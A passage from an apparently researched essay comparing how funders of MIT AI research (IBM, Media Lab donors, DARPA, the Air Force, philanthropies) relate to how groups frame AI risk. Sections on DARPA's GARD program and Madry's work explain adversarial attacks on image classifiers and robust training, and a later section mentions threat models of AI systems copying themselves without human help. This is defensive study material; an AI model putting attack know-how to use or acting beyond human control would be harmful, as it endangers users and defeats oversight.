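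The companies behind the partnership were not among the named donors to the Ethics and Governance fund. A colleague's email suggests that the Media Lab was paying to support the partnership, so leaving would have saved money. Ochigame says the lab stayed because Ito, its director, wanted to remain on good terms with executives and investors. Ito had described one of them, Siegel, as a "potential funder". On this account, the hope of future donations affected Ito's decisions about the lab's alliances. It did not stop researchers in his own group from reaching and writing down conclusions that the industry disliked.

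Etulain and colleagues report results that fit poorly with Ochigame's broader claim. One in four of the fund's grantees linked their work to specific policy changes, including a ban on face surveillance in Massachusetts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, won two legal rulings against the use of AI to implicate or imprison people. Ochigame says the industry opposes such limits on using the technology. The grantees were describing their own achievements to evaluators hired on behalf of the donors, so they may have exaggerated their influence. But the fund still supported some groups that worked to restrict AI, which makes it less likely that its purpose was to keep research away from restrictive laws.

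Ochigame also claims that most well-funded work on ethical AI fits the industry's agenda, but gives examples rather than a count. One example is Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist whose 2012 paper with Microsoft colleagues arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness. Dwork told Ochigame that she had long been personally concerned about discriminatory advertising. Microsoft managers encouraged this interest because the company was building an advertising system and wanted to avoid trouble with regulators. Her case illustrates how a sponsor can help a researcher's existing interest grow, but it can't show how common that is.

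The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger had independently reached a similar conclusion eight months before Ochigame's essay, accusing companies of "ethics washing", according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). *Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022) later reprinted Ochigame's essay.

Omidyar funds The Intercept, as the essay discloses, so Omidyar's money supported both the fund and the outlet that published an attack on it. Predicting the framing from the donor would have given the wrong answer for at least one of them. California voters rejected S.B. 10 in a November 2020 referendum, so it never took effect.

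### Joy Buolamwini's audits of face analysis

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Media Lab, tested the industry's own products. In February 2018 she and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They tested systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. In August 2018 Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji retested these systems and added systems from Amazon and Kairos.

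| System | Errors on lighter-skinned men, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had reduced their errors by the second. IBM released a new version of its system soon after *Gender Shades* appeared. Amazon disputed the findings, arguing that the researchers had tested face analysis rather than the face recognition it offered to police, and that they had not used its recommended settings.

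"Gender Shades" criticized commercial AI systems even though companies funded MIT and Microsoft, whose system it tested, employed one of its two authors. Corporate members helped to finance the Media Lab, although their pooled fees are hard to trace to one student's project. IBM had promised MIT $240 million only five months before the paper reported that IBM's system had the highest error rate for darker-skinned women of the three systems tested. But Joy Buolamwini, the MIT student who led the research, did not work in IBM's lab or need an IBM partner. The case therefore shows that IBM's money did not prevent criticism from elsewhere at MIT, but it does not show whether the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab would have funded the audit.

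The companies' responses depended on the remedy Buolamwini sought. Microsoft and IBM could address her complaint about error rates with better engineering, and did so within months. She also wanted limits on how police use the technology, and called for a moratorium in testimony to Congress in 2019. A more accurate system would not have met that demand and might even have made surveillance more effective.

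The companies did not restrict sales until June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year and later extended the suspension, and Microsoft said it would not sell to US police departments until a federal law regulated the technology. The audits had made the errors widely known, but they probably would not have led to these restrictions without the protests.

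### Marzyeh Ghassemi's group

Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT computer scientist who studies AI in health care, has funding from several kinds of sponsor. Ghassemi is the senior author of the paper on overconfident models that the Watson lab helped fund, and also worked with Bryutkin on probes. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Marzyeh Ghassemi*, Ghassemi received a Google Research Scholar Award and a National Science Foundation CAREER award in 2024 and became an early career fellow of Schmidt Sciences. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences, so the fellowship is also technology money, though from a philanthropy.

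Unlike the IBM-funded paper, the fellowship project addresses the danger of medical AI that is biased against "women, minorities, and other underrepresented groups". Ghassemi plans to remove biased or misleading information from the data before training and to build tools that monitor a system as medical practice changes. Community Jameel's *AI medical tools downplay symptoms in women and ethnic minorities* quotes Ghassemi telling the Financial Times that some patients could get "much less supportive guidance" because of the race a model perceives. Ghassemi also hoped that the field would turn to gaps in health care and spend less effort on small gains in tasks that doctors already do well.

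Five of Ghassemi's studies from 2026 appear on MIT EECS's *Marzyeh Ghassemi*, and their short descriptions cover more than one framing:

| Month | Subject | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|
| January | Mistaken correlations that average scores hide | Trustworthy-AI |
| March | Overconfident language models | Trustworthy-AI |
| May | Removing bias from vision models | Near-term-harm |
| July | Testing image and text generators for the ability to make illegal content involving children | Near-term-harm |
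| August | Medical advice from AI to experts and non-experts | Trustworthy-AI |

Some of these could reasonably be classified differently. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts in the August study tended to trust the AI's advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to notice the mistakes. That is a failure of reliability, but it could also become a problem of unequal care if the people relying on the software were patients without access to a doctor.

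Both the IBM-funded paper and the Schmidt fellowship involve Ghassemi, so training or general outlook can't explain the difference between them. Ghassemi most likely has several interests and takes each to a sponsor that shares it. IBM sells language models and benefits from knowing when they are wrong. Schmidt Sciences awarded its fellowship under the heading "Responsibility", where unequal treatment of patients is an obvious subject. IBM's support has evidently not stopped Ghassemi from criticising medical AI in public.

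Papers with different funders differ much less in the remedies they propose than in the dangers they describe. Whether IBM or a philanthropy pays, the remedies are technical work such as cleaning data, monitoring systems and measuring uncertainty. Not every technical remedy in an IBM-funded paper should be attributed to IBM, since computer scientists are good at building such things and are expected to do so in their field's journals and conferences. The same training that leads a researcher to propose a technical remedy also makes the researcher attractive to a technology company, so the remedy and the funding have a common cause.

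### Topic and remedy

Company funding at MIT is most clearly associated with the trustworthy-AI framing. It is also compatible with research on discrimination if the proposed remedy is something an engineer can build. The funding restricts the choice of topic most within a company's own program. A project at the successor to the Watson lab needs an IBM co-leader, so the lab is very unlikely to take on research into getting rid of IBM's products without replacing them. But a professor can take the same idea to another sponsor, as Ghassemi's mixture of funding suggests.

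It is harder to tell whether company funding restricts the remedies researchers propose. The IBM-funded work described here proposes technical remedies, while researchers at the Media Lab, which relies on pooled fees and philanthropic grants, called for limits on pretrial scores and face recognition. A sponsor's control over individual projects could explain this difference, but the two labs also attract different people. Someone who wants to campaign against a technology has little reason to apply to a lab whose purpose includes improving it.

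The Watson lab turned down more than 200 proposals in its first four years, and reading them would help to distinguish between these explanations. If they included well-reviewed plans to study bans or the loss of human control, that would suggest the lab selected against those subjects. If nobody had proposed such work, self-selection would be more likely, though some professors might not have applied because they expected a refusal. MIT and IBM have not published the rejected proposals, and the funded papers alone don't show what was rejected or never proposed.

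## Groups paid by defense agencies

Unlike the Watson lab, defense agencies often publish what they will not fund. Before researchers apply, they read a call for proposals that sets out the problem, the measure of success and the excluded subjects. The call shows how the agency described the risk before any professor wrote a proposal.

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) paid for 14.4% of MIT's campus research in fiscal 2025. Presumably only a small part of that research concerns AI risk. The relevant money comes mainly through an Air Force program on campus, contracts with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the department.

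### The Air Force accelerator

When the Air Force launched its AI accelerator at MIT in May 2019, it planned to invest $15 million a year and support at least ten projects, according to Campus Technology's *MIT, Air Force Launch AI Accelerator* (2019). At that rate, it would have spent $75 million by the renewal in May 2024. The renewal announcement gives no amount for the next five years. Some of the money may go to Lincoln Laboratory, but MIT has restricted access to the grant software that might have shown how it is divided.

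The DAF-MIT AI Accelerator now has more than 20 projects. By 2024, it had involved over 150 faculty, researchers and students and produced nearly 500 papers. Its examples of success include a scheduling assistant for aircrews and a way to navigate by the Earth's magnetic field from inside an airplane. Neither is research on AI risk, so anyone who treated all the papers as risk research would mostly be classifying ordinary engineering.

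The Air Force is closely involved in the projects. Of the 17 people on the accelerator's staff page, 16 are from the Air Force and one is from MIT. Seven are project liaisons, and other service members work inside the research teams. The liaisons' main job is to connect the researchers with Air Force units that might use the results, whereas an IBM scientist has to want a project before it can start.

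Some project titles on the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's list resemble the language of AI safety. One project aims to improve human-machine collaboration through "Explainable AI and Transparent Value Alignment". Researchers who fear losing control of AI also talk about aligning its values with people's, but this title could equally describe making a pilot's goals clear to a machine and the machine's goals clear to the pilot. A coder who had only the title would have to record the danger as "not stated". Another title, about AI models for decisions on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, doesn't mention any danger from the surveillance itself.

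*How novice coders can develop AI programs for military applications* (Wahl, 2026) does mention harm to bystanders. It describes an Air Force cadet with no coding experience who used chatbots to build an application for tactical teams. The application's planned functions included target recognition and "autonomous striking", and one of its aims was to reduce collateral damage. The article therefore presents civilians as people whom better software might spare. It doesn't discuss what happens if the software picks the wrong target, or whether a novice's program should help choose targets.

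The accelerator was still active in July 2026, although relations between MIT and the Pentagon had worsened. In February, Secretary Pete Hegseth accused MIT and similar universities of "woke indoctrination" and cancelled seven fellowships for senior officers at MIT, according to The Tech's *Pentagon to cut senior officer fellowship programs at MIT, other top schools* (2026). The order covered officers' education, not research contracts. Ma (2026), in *Pentagon chief blocks officers from attending Ivy League schools*, noted that some of the affected universities were also military partners on AI. Carnegie Mellon, for example, hosts the Army's AI center.

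### Lincoln Laboratory

Public accounts do not show how much of the $1.3 billion that Lincoln Laboratory received in fiscal 2024 went to research on AI risk. Some of its work is classified, so its published papers are an incomplete record. The laboratory also trains future officers, and its *Military Fellows* describes a program with the Special Operations Command that grew from eight cadets in 2020 to more than 100 a year.

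The laboratory's open publications on AI risk are mostly about reliability. *Tools and Practices for Responsible AI Engineering* (2022), by Ryan Soklaski and colleagues, presents software for testing machine-learning systems and describes responsible AI as building accurate systems that also have properties such as robustness and explainability. An engineer can measure both properties without asking what the system is for, so a robust targeting system could meet this definition even if no one ought to use it.

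Another Lincoln team tested whether people can check rules written in formal logic. Engineers sometimes use such rules to specify what an autonomous system must and must not do, partly so that people can check them. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann asked 62 people whether sets of these rules would keep a simulated agent safe and let it finish a game of capture the flag. On average, participants were right 45% of the time. This is a problem for the Air Force if operators approve rules they have misunderstood, and for Tegmark, whose plan for trusting a superintelligence depends on a correct specification of what it should do. The paper presents the danger as a failure to check autonomous systems properly, which fits the trustworthy-AI framing.

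### How a DARPA program works

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It hires program managers for a few years, and each one designs research programs and pays outside teams to carry them out. A good example is DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), a call for research on machine-learning systems that an attacker can fool. The schedule was as follows:

1. DARPA met possible applicants on February 6, 2019, and posted the call six days later.
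2. Short abstracts were due on February 26 and full proposals on April 11.
3. After a scientific review, DARPA would choose several teams to develop defenses and one to build the system for testing them. No organisation could do both jobs.
4. The work would last four years, in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. Applicants were to assume a start in December 2019.
5. DARPA would review the teams twice a year. They also had to speak to the program manager every month, report their technical progress every quarter and hand over their source code.

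The call set no amount for individual awards. Intel, which led a team with Georgia Tech, described its share as a "multimillion-dollar" effort over four years.

DARPA also fixed the measure of success in advance. Let N be a system's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P its accuracy under attack with no defense, B its accuracy under attack with an existing defense, and M its accuracy under attack with the team's new one. The two main scores are:

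success rate = (M − P) ÷ (N − P)

improvement over the existing defense = (M − P) ÷ (B − P)

Suppose an image classifier is right 95% of the time, an attack cuts that to 5%, an existing defense restores it to 30%, and a new defense restores it to 50%. The new defense recovers 45 of the 90 points lost, a success rate of 0.5. The existing defense recovers 25 points, so the improvement is 45 ÷ 25 = 1.8. For images, the first phase required a success rate above 0.3 and an improvement above 1.3, so this team would pass. The second phase required more than 0.7 and 2, so the new defense would have to restore accuracy to above 68%.

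By this point the call has settled most of the framing. It defines the danger as someone manipulating a system's inputs, and the remedy as a defense that restores accuracy. It hardly mentions people. DARPA instead describes the risk to the systems, writing that the lack of good defenses leaves "advanced systems vulnerable and exposed". The call excludes data theft and privacy, and it has no score or phase for research on questions such as whether police should use a classifier at all.

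DARPA also excluded attacks on military systems and the use of military datasets, because it considered GARD basic research. One of its examples of an attack is a sticker on a street sign. When DARPA (2021) released GARD's testing tools to the public, it also gave civilian examples, including altered online recommendations and the disruption of a self-driving vehicle. A paper from such a program may therefore discuss self-driving cars and never mention a weapon. Coders who hide the acknowledgement, as they should, might never guess that a defense agency paid for it.

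DARPA requires much less agreement from the researchers it funds than the Future of Life Institute does. The institute's fellows must connect their research to existential catastrophe, while a GARD team only had to raise M. Researchers could have submitted the same proposal whether they feared extinction, feared car crashes or just liked the mathematics. The program could narrow their topics and vocabulary without revealing why they did the work.

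### The dangers in defense-funded papers

Other papers with defense sponsors describe equally narrow dangers. In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (2023), Makram Chahine and colleagues in Daniela Rus's MIT laboratory trained drones to fly to a target in one setting and tested them in very different ones. The accelerator helped pay for the research, as did Boeing and Schmidt Futures, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy. The danger described is that a drone will fail when the scenery changes. The 2026 paper by Haklay and colleagues, whose acknowledgments include the Army Research Laboratory and DARPA, describes the danger that researchers will trust a poor test of AI agents.

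| Work | Danger | People at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drone navigation | Failure in unfamiliar surroundings | Not stated |
| Tests of interpretability agents | Misplaced trust in a test | Not stated |
| Rules in formal logic | People approve rules that don't work | Not stated |
| GARD call | Attackers fool a system | Not stated |
| Cadet's application | Collateral damage; loss of service members | Bystanders and service members |

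Neither misuse by the state nor loss of human control over advanced AI is the main danger in any of these papers. This is only weak evidence that defense agencies discourage such subjects, because papers on drone navigation rarely discuss surveillance, whoever pays for them. The IBM-funded paper on overconfident models does not discuss it either. A fair test would compare papers on the same subject with and without defense money, ideally by the same people.

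### The Pentagon's AI ethics principles

Outside its research contracts, the Pentagon has written about AI's dangers in broader terms. In 2018 it asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee under Eric Schmidt, to propose ethical principles for its use of AI. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, from October 2019, covers both combat and other uses. The Pentagon adopted a revised version in February 2020, which *Taming the Killer Robot* summarises. The revision kept the five headings but changed some of what they cover:

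| Principle | The board's proposal | The adopted version |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible | Adds "care" to judgment |
| Equitable | Avoid unintended bias that would harm people | Minimise unintended bias |
| Traceable | Experts can understand and audit the system | Much the same |
| Reliable | Test safety, security and robustness | Test safety, security and effectiveness |
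| Governable | Avoid unintended harm; be able to shut down systems that escalate a conflict or otherwise misbehave | Be able to shut down systems that show unintended behavior |

The fifth principle comes closest to the fear of losing control, although it concerns a particular weapon or program rather than the future of humanity. The second comes closest to the near-term-harm framing, but the adopted version no longer mentions the people who would be harmed.

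MIT's documented part in this was small. The Defense Innovation Board held its expert sessions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. The only MIT participant it names is Joichi Ito of the Media Lab, and it notes that participants did not necessarily endorse the result. The board also interviewed a government affairs adviser from the Future of Life Institute. Ochigame accused MIT in The Intercept of helping the military "brush aside the moral complexities of drone warfare", partly by advising on principles that allow deliberately biased algorithms and omit the word "fairness".

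The board's advice on research matters more for MIT's sponsors. Under a heading on implementing the ethics principles, the board recommended a university research program on "AI safety, security, and robustness". It had turned a question about ethics into a request for engineering before any university could apply.

The Pentagon's priorities changed sharply in January 2026, when the Department of War (2026) told its staff in a strategy memo to tolerate "imperfect alignment" because moving too slowly would be worse. Under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", the department banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers and required contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use". It also ordered officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the memo. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026)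 reported that the strategy omits the ethics principles but does not explicitly withdraw the older preference for human control over autonomous weapons. The Department of the Air Force, which sponsors the accelerator, followed with its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, in which the Air Force secretary calls for leaders to "dismantle barriers" and links the strategy to "air and space dominance".

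The accelerator still promises the "ethical use of AI technologies" on a web page edited since the department changed its name. But the sponsor now describes slowness as a greater risk than misaligned AI, a change that no MIT researcher caused. If defense money shapes how researchers write, accelerator papers should start to contain less about ethics and more about speed. This would probably take a year or two because some projects are already under way.

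### Aleksander Madry's robustness research

The research group of MIT computer scientist Aleksander Madry has changed sponsors several times. It kept studying why machine-learning systems fail while science agencies, companies, a philanthropy and the military funded it. This is the closest thing at MIT to an experiment on funding and framing, though the sponsors were not assigned at random.

Madry is best known for work on *adversarial examples*, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a system fail. A network may recognise a photograph of a pig but call it an airliner after changes to the pixels that no person would notice. Random changes of the same size rarely have this effect, so the attacker has to look for the changes that most increase the network's error.

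In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and four colleagues trained networks against the worst change they could find. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to make its average error on the training images small. Their version instead solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no pixel in δ larger than ε

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The training repeats three steps:

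1. Start near a training image and change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. Do this several times, and cut back any change larger than ε.
2. Adjust the weights so that the network labels the altered image correctly.
3. Go on to the next images, and attack the improved network.

On a standard set of small photographs, an ordinary network was right 95.2% of the time without an attack and 3.5% of the time under a strong one. The robust network scored 87.3% without an attack and 45.8% with one. DARPA's later formula gives a success rate of (45.8 − 3.5) ÷ (95.2 − 3.5) = 0.46. The method somewhat reduces accuracy when there is no attack, takes a lot of computing, and protects only against the kind of change used in training.

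Robustness can serve several purposes. A carmaker wants a camera that can read a defaced stop sign, and an air force wants one that an enemy can't fool. People who fear losing control of AI care about robustness because, if no one can guarantee how a simple image classifier behaves in the worst case, it will be even harder to guarantee the behavior of a system that can plan. Open Philanthropy's $1.43 million grant in early 2021 covered three years of Madry's research "as a means to improve AI safety".

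Madry's research was already famous by February 2019, when DARPA's GARD call named "the Madry defense" as an example of an existing defense that new ones should beat. In this case, the sponsor took part of its vocabulary from the researcher. Madry's group later thanked DARPA in several papers, but the acknowledgements give a contract number and no program name, so they don't establish that the money came from GARD.

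Four later papers allow a comparison across sponsors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that networks fail because they rely on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. *Datamodels* (2022) predicts how a model's output depends on the examples in its training data. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023) adds invisible changes to a photograph so that AI tools can't convincingly alter it. *ContextCite* (2024) traces a chatbot's statement to the part of a document that led to it.

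| Year and subject | Sponsors named | Danger in the opening | Closest framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, robust training | National Science Foundation, Google, Sloan Foundation | Attacks on security-critical systems, such as self-driving cars | Trustworthy-AI |
| 2019, hidden patterns | National Science Foundation, Microsoft, Intel, Watson lab, Analog Devices | Brittle networks | Trustworthy-AI |
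| 2022, training data | National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, DARPA, Air Force | Hidden biases and misleading correlations | Trustworthy-AI |
| 2023, image editing | National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, DARPA | Malicious editing of people's photographs | Near-term-harm |
| 2024, chatbot sources | National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy | Misread or invented statements | Trustworthy-AI |

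None of the five papers opens by presenting extinction or loss of control as the danger, including the three that thank Open Philanthropy. The papers with defense funding don't open with military threats either. The paper that most clearly opens with a near-term harm was funded by both a catastrophic-risk philanthropy and a defense agency, the opposite of what one would predict from either sponsor. Its remedy also goes beyond engineering, as it argues that the companies that make image generators should take responsibility for protecting photographs.

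The sponsors therefore seem to have had little effect on how these papers begin, but the comparison has limits. The group's subjects also depended on the available technology, and a paper on AI image editing would have made little sense before good image generators became public in 2022. Open Philanthropy and DARPA appear together in two of the papers, so their effects can't be separated there. The National Science Foundation supported all five, which may have given the group enough independence to ignore other sponsors' preferences. The grants may also have determined how many students Madry could hire, which the openings wouldn't show.

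In 2023 Madry went on leave from MIT and joined OpenAI. That October the company announced that he would lead its new Preparedness team, which would study catastrophic risks from advanced models, including cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and AI systems that copy themselves and adapt without human help. The last is a form of loss of control, and none of the five MIT papers opens with anything similar. In December the team published a framework for rating a model's catastrophic risks before OpenAI releases it.

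The new framing appeared when Madry joined OpenAI, but the timing doesn't establish that the company influenced him. OpenAI had defined the team's purpose, so the announcement is better evidence of the company's framing than of his. He may also have worried about catastrophe for years without writing about it in papers on image classifiers, and taken the job for that reason. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction. Many people in the field began to talk about catastrophe that year without changing jobs.

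*ContextCite*, which Madry co-authored, appeared in September 2024, well after he had led OpenAI's Preparedness team. The paper is about whether a chatbot's answer matches its source, and Madry did not carry the catastrophic framing from OpenAI into this work with his MIT group. The framing seems to have depended on the task, even for the same person at about the same time.

Madry's move to OpenAI also complicates the link between company money and the trustworthy-AI framing. OpenAI is a company, but its founders started it as a nonprofit in 2015, partly out of concern about advanced AI, so its influence on framing may resemble Open Philanthropy's more than IBM's. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry from its Preparedness team to research on AI reasoning. If he wrote less about catastrophe after that, the change in his job could be the reason.

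## Comparing the groups side by side

Public sources contain enough information about six MIT groups, including Madry's, to compare their sponsors with their framings. Each group has or had a single leader. The table also includes the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and Lincoln Laboratory, two larger laboratories that each mainly serve one sponsor. It omits the Air Force accelerator because many of its projects have little to do with AI risk.

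| Group | Main sponsor | Other known sponsors | Leader's background | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark AI Safety Group | Jaan Tallinn | National Science Foundation, other private donors | Physics | Existential-risk |
| FutureTech (Thompson) | Open Philanthropy | National Science Foundation, Accenture, IBM, Air Force, Lincoln Laboratory | Economics | Not stated, though its risk catalogue covers all three |
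| Algorithmic Alignment Group (Hadfield-Menell) | Probably Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | Computer science | Mostly not stated |
| Madry's group | National Science Foundation or Open Philanthropy | DARPA, Air Force, Google, Microsoft, Intel, Watson lab | Computer science | Trustworthy-AI |
| Ghassemi's group | Unclear | National Science Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google, Watson lab | Computer science | Trustworthy-AI and near-term-harm |
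| Media Lab AI ethics group (Ito) | Probably Omidyar and Hoffman, through the ethics fund | Member companies | Technology investment | Near-term-harm |
| Watson lab | IBM | Samsung, Wells Fargo and other members | Several leaders | Trustworthy-AI |
| Lincoln Laboratory | Department of Defense | Not known | Several leaders | Trustworthy-AI |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. Madry's row lists two main sponsors because the National Science Foundation supported all five papers compared earlier and Open Philanthropy made a $1.43 million grant. The description of how Hadfield-Menell's group frames risk is based mostly on the titles of its papers, and the full texts might change it.

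### How well the sponsor predicts the framing

The obvious way to predict a group's framing from its main sponsor alone is to guess existential-risk for catastrophic-risk philanthropy and trustworthy-AI for a company or a defense agency, and to make no guess otherwise. This rule predicts the framing correctly for Tegmark's group and the two large laboratories, but incorrectly for FutureTech and Hadfield-Menell's group. It makes no prediction for Ghassemi's or Ito's group. For Madry's group, it makes either no prediction or a wrong one, depending on which sponsor counts as the main one.

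That makes three correct guesses out of eight. Among the six groups with a single leader, the rule is right only once. Someone who ignored the money and wrote "not stated" every time would be right twice.

The leader's discipline is harder to score as a predictor, because the table has only one physicist, one economist and one technology investor. A rule that physicists worry about extinction is bound to fit when Tegmark is the only physicist. The three computer scientists allow a slightly better test. Guessing that they all use the trustworthy-AI framing would be right for Madry, half right for Ghassemi and wrong for Hadfield-Menell.

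Researchers' previous laboratories don't help much to predict their framing either. Hadfield-Menell came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which has a clear position on AI risk and works on keeping advanced AI under human control. That background would suggest the existential-risk framing, but the titles of his group's papers mostly don't reflect it. Tegmark came to AI from cosmology, which gives no reason to expect a particular framing.

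The comparison is fairer if each rule only has to predict whether a group uses the trustworthy-AI framing. The sponsor rule predicts this framing only for groups funded by companies or defense agencies, and the discipline rule predicts it only for computer scientists. This comparison excludes Ghassemi's group because it uses two framings.

| Rule | Five groups with one leader | With the two large laboratories |
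|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | 4 of 5 right | 6 of 7 right |
| Leader's discipline | 4 of 5 right | Not testable |
| Always answer no | 4 of 5 right | 4 of 7 right |

For the five groups, predicting from either the sponsor or the discipline is no more accurate than answering no every time. The sponsor rule gives a no for all five, since none has a company or a defense agency as its main sponsor. It has an advantage only when the two large laboratories are included, and their sponsors largely decide the laboratories' purpose.

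This is a small, non-random sample of groups, included because they were easy to find through a grant list, a news story or their own web pages. With so few groups, changing one label would make a large difference. If the full texts from Hadfield-Menell's group turned out to be mostly about loss of control, the sponsor rule would correctly predict the framing of two of the six groups instead of one.

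### When the grant category supplies the framing

The sponsor rule would have been much more accurate if the framings had come from grant records. Open Philanthropy categorizes its FutureTech awards as "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", which is the funder's framing, not the group's. A coder who confused the two would classify both FutureTech and Hadfield-Menell's group as existential-risk. Philanthropic funding would then predict the framing of all three groups, with no change in what the researchers wrote.

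This is circular because the funder's view appears on both sides of the comparison. Some of that view is unavoidable on the funding side, since a catastrophic-risk philanthropy is defined by its worry about catastrophe. That does no harm as long as the evidence for how researchers frame risk comes only from what they themselves write or say.

The choice of groups can also be circular. If someone looks for MIT researchers worried about extinction by searching philanthropies' grant lists, every researcher they find will have philanthropic funding. The search would miss a professor who has the same worry but only a National Science Foundation grant.

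One way to avoid this second problem is to start with a complete list of professors and look up everyone's funding. The other is to start with people who have publicly taken a position and then look up who funds them.

### Company money among computer science professors

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) took the complete lists of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and kept the tenured and tenure-track research professors. They recorded whether each professor had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. If a professor's website had too little information, they marked the answer "unknown". If there was a CV, they treated it as complete. They also recorded who had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015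 and April 2020.

Their headline comparison is that 58% of professors with an ethics paper had received company money, against 52% of all professors, leaving out the unknowns in both cases. But "all professors" includes the ones with an ethics paper, so the two groups overlap. Subtracting gives two separate groups:

| Professors at the four universities | Company money | No company money | Unknown | Share with company money, where known |
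|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |
| Without one | 58 | 58 | 102 | 50% |
| All | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |

The gap between the separate groups is 7.6 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain it, we can divide it by its standard error, which measures how much such a gap typically varies by chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ is 19/33, p₂ is 58/116, p is the share for both groups together (77/149), and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, 33 and 116. This gives z = 0.076 ÷ 0.099 = 0.77. If the two groups had the same rate of company funding, a gap at least this large would turn up about 44% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 12 percentage points lower to 27 points higher for the professors with an ethics paper. The data are therefore compatible with both no difference and quite a large one.

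Working on AI at all may matter more than writing about its ethics. Among professors who work on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding had company money, also 58%. Among the rest of the faculty, 29 of 66 did, or 44%. This gap is larger, though chance could produce a gap this size about 9% of the time. Abdalla and Abdalla present the AI faculty separately because companies' general interest in AI could explain much of the pattern.

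In a 2020 interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity*, Abdalla said that adding more companies to the list of 14 would only strengthen the paper's conclusions. A longer list can only raise the count of professors with company money, but it could weaken the comparison between professors who wrote about ethics and those who didn't if the extra companies mostly funded the second group.

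Abdalla and Abdalla also give a broader count that includes past jobs and student fellowships. This comparison omits it because the rows for the four universities in its AI faculty table add up to 61 professors with company ties, but the listed total is 75.

For MIT alone, the numbers are too small to settle anything. The study covers 66 MIT professors: 22 had company money, 14 had none and 30 were unknown. Nine of the 66 had an ethics paper, and of these two had company money, two had none and five were unknown. Among professors with known funding, the order is the reverse of the one for all four universities, with 50% for those with an ethics paper and 63% for the others. But the first of these figures describes only four people. The unknowns allow almost anything:

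| MIT professors | If no unknown had company money | If every unknown had it |
|---|---|---|
| With an ethics paper | 2 of 9 (22%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| Without one | 20 of 57 (35%) | 45 of 57 (79%) |

At the extremes, the professors with an ethics paper were 57 percentage points less likely or 43 points more likely than their colleagues to have company funding.

CVs probably also miss a good deal of company money. In the 2020–21 academic year, the Watson lab alone had more than 100 active principal investigators at MIT, while Abdalla and Abdalla found 22 computer science professors with money from any of the 14 companies. Both numbers could be right, since the lab's investigators may not all have been computer scientists, but the difference is large enough to raise doubts about whether every "no" was correct.

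The study also records whether professors have worked on ethics, not how they frame AI risk. A single paper is enough to count, whatever danger or remedy it describes. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that company money encourages the view that social problems have technical solutions, but they did not classify the papers to test this. They don't claim that companies intend to steer academics, and they did not count philanthropic money.

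### What companies and universities write about

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the content of papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability.

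Each institution gets credit for its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, MIT produced 607 papers on generative AI, third among the universities after Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

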